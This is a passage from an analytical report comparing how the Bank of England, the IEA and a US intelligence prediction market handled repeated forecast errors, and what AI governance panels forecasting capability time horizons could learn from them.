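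The report examines how much of the Bank's forecast error came from bad luck and how much from bad assumptions. In August 2021 the Bank expected inflation to peak at 4.0%. It reached 10.8% at the end of 2022, 8.2 percentage points above the forecast for that quarter. When staff reran the forecast with actual energy prices, about half of the error disappeared. Other global shocks explained most of the rest. But these shocks could not fully explain why inflation then stayed high, and the Bank's forecasts for two and three years ahead were repeatedly too low.

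The Bank knew for years about an older error, in its unemployment forecasts, but this was not enough to correct it. In 2015 its own evaluation office found that these forecasts were persistently wrong in one direction. Over the next four years, forecasts made two years ahead were still too high by an average of 0.8 percentage points. The unemployment forecasts, unlike the inflation forecasts, also failed a test that compares revisions with later errors, so the Bank could have made better use of new information.

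It is too early to measure whether the reforms have made the Bank quicker to revise. Most of the forecasts in the evaluation predate them. Nobody can score a three-year forecast from July 2026 until 2029, and the Bank prefers to score growth forecasts against statistics published another three years later. Even then, the errors might be smaller only because the economy had become easier to predict. The best evidence would be a larger fall in the Bank's errors than in those of the central banks in Bernanke's comparison.

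### Crowd forecasts in US intelligence

From 2010 to 2020, US intelligence agencies ran a prediction market on their classified network. Staff traded points instead of money, and about 4,300 people made some 190,000 forecasts. The market price could change as soon as news arrived, while a written report stayed the same until somebody replaced it.

In a 2018 study, researchers compared the market with 41 intelligence reports. The reports mostly used phrases such as "moderate confidence" instead of numbers, so five experienced analysts read them and estimated the probability the reports implied for each of 99 possible events. These probabilities differed from the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't) by an average of 0.42, compared with 0.30 for the market.

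The market had an advantage because its forecasts were more recent. When the readers also took later events into account, the reports' average error fell only to 0.39, so newer information doesn't seem to explain most of the difference.

More seriously, a later reanalysis found that the probabilities the readers attributed to each report were closely related to the forecasts they had stated before reading it. Those forecasts were about as accurate as the market's. The original study therefore shows that the market did better than these readers' interpretations of the reports, but it is much weaker evidence that the market did better than intelligence analysts.

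The well-known claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30% has a similar weakness. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* attributes part of the difference to a better method of combining the forecasts. Officials still had good reason to look at the market, because an estimate updated every day would be useful even if it were only as good as an analyst's.

Hardly anyone used it. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, interviewed 25 national security professionals who knew about the agencies' crowd forecasts. One estimated that only ten to 20 finished intelligence reports had cited the market in its whole existence. The interviewees gave several reasons, often more than one each:

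| Reason | Share of interviewees |
|---|---|
| Analysts had no professional incentive to use the forecasts, and no office was responsible for them | 60% |
| Decision-makers were not interested in numerical probabilities | 56% |
| Analysts and officials didn't know how accurate the forecasts were | 48% |
| The platforms were hard to use | 8% |
| People didn't trust methods they could not follow | 8% |

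Some analysts may have seen the market as a threat, because it gave junior staff the same say as senior ones and recorded who had been wrong. One interviewee argued that most important decisions don't depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%, which is true unless the threshold for acting lies between the two numbers.

The market also had no permanent operator. The National Intelligence Council, which coordinates analysis across the agencies, took it over but then handed it back to the research agency that had helped create it. That agency's job was to develop new methods, and it did not think it should run established ones. Funding for the market ended in 2020.

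These interviews show what people close to the programme believed, and those people may have been wrong about the causes. But the official assessment changes no sooner than before if nobody consults the market, even when the market reacts to news in a day.

Samotin and colleagues also asked whether analysts should have to mention crowd forecasts in their reports and explain any disagreement. Sixty percent of interviewees said yes, while others feared that analysts would treat the requirement as a formality. Nobody has tested who is right, partly because earlier research programmes mainly studied how accurate crowds were. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* notes this focus and proposes that the agencies resume the work.

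### Comparing the institutions

Four features could plausibly make an institution learn faster from repeated forecasts.

| Feature | IEA on solar | Bank of England | US crowd forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring of past forecasts | Mostly by outsiders | By its staff, now in a public report | Yes, by researchers |
| Published explanation of errors | Limited, according to critics | About once a year before the review, and now in more depth | Little, because the platforms did not systematically collect reasons |
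| Outside challenge | From researchers, journalists and campaigners | From formal reviews in 2012 and 2024 | From the crowd itself, but analysts rarely looked at it |
| Duty to respond | None evident | A public commitment to act on the 2024 review | None |

Scoring and outside challenge weren't enough by themselves. US researchers scored the crowd's forecasts, but analysts were not required to consider them. The IEA's critics published its errors for years, but the agency could reply that it had made no forecast. The Bank had an outside review in 2012 and an internal one in 2015, but made its broadest public commitment only after inflation reached 10.8%.

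This suggests that a duty to respond may be the most important missing feature, but three cases can't prove it, and the institutions differ in many other ways. The Bank gets new inflation figures every month and has a target that everyone can check, whereas the IEA describes futures decades away. These cases may also make repetition look less useful than it is, because an institution that revised its beliefs promptly would attract fewer critics and reviews.

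### What AI bodies can learn from these cases

An AI panel could easily repeat the IEA's mistake by updating its figure for current capability in every report while keeping an old rate of progress. GO-Science's 2026 scenarios came close to this by pairing a recent time horizon with an old doubling time. Comparing a body's last few reports is a simple way to check whether only the starting point has changed.

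AI governance bodies could also copy the way the Bank explains its errors. Suppose a panel predicts a time horizon of 20 hours and the result is 40, but developers spent far more on computing power than the panel had assumed. The panel can calculate what it would have predicted with the correct spending. If the answer is 35 hours, the panel understood the trend but misjudged spending. If the answer is 22, it was probably wrong about how spending affects capability. The same calculation would stop a body from blaming every error in a scenario on unexpected policies.

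But AI governance bodies don't have time to learn as slowly as these institutions. The IEA's 2010 scenario was too low by a factor of about ten, or about 3.3 doublings, after seven years. If time horizons double every four to seven months, a panel that assumes no further progress will be off by the same factor in 13 to 23 months, possibly before its second annual report.

The Bank's statistical methods will be harder to copy. Its evaluation covers about 43 quarterly forecasts made over more than ten years, while an annual AI panel would have only ten after a decade. The Bank can also compare forecasts from 2015 and 2025 because inflation means nearly the same thing in both years. The same is true of a gigawatt of solar capacity, but METR changed the set of tasks behind its time horizons twice in 2026.

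Even economic statistics change somewhat after publication. The Bank's growth forecasts look more accurate when its staff score them against the first published figures than against the revised ones.

A completely new test is a bigger problem because the old forecast may have no result to compare with. Evaluators can link the two tests by running the same models on both. If several models have time horizons about 25% shorter on the new tasks, a panel could convert its old forecast of 40 hours to 30. This works only if the difference is similar for all models. Claude Opus 4.6's estimate dropped sharply without METR's public tasks, which suggests that the difference may vary between models. If it does, a panel could mistake a change in the test for a change in AI progress.
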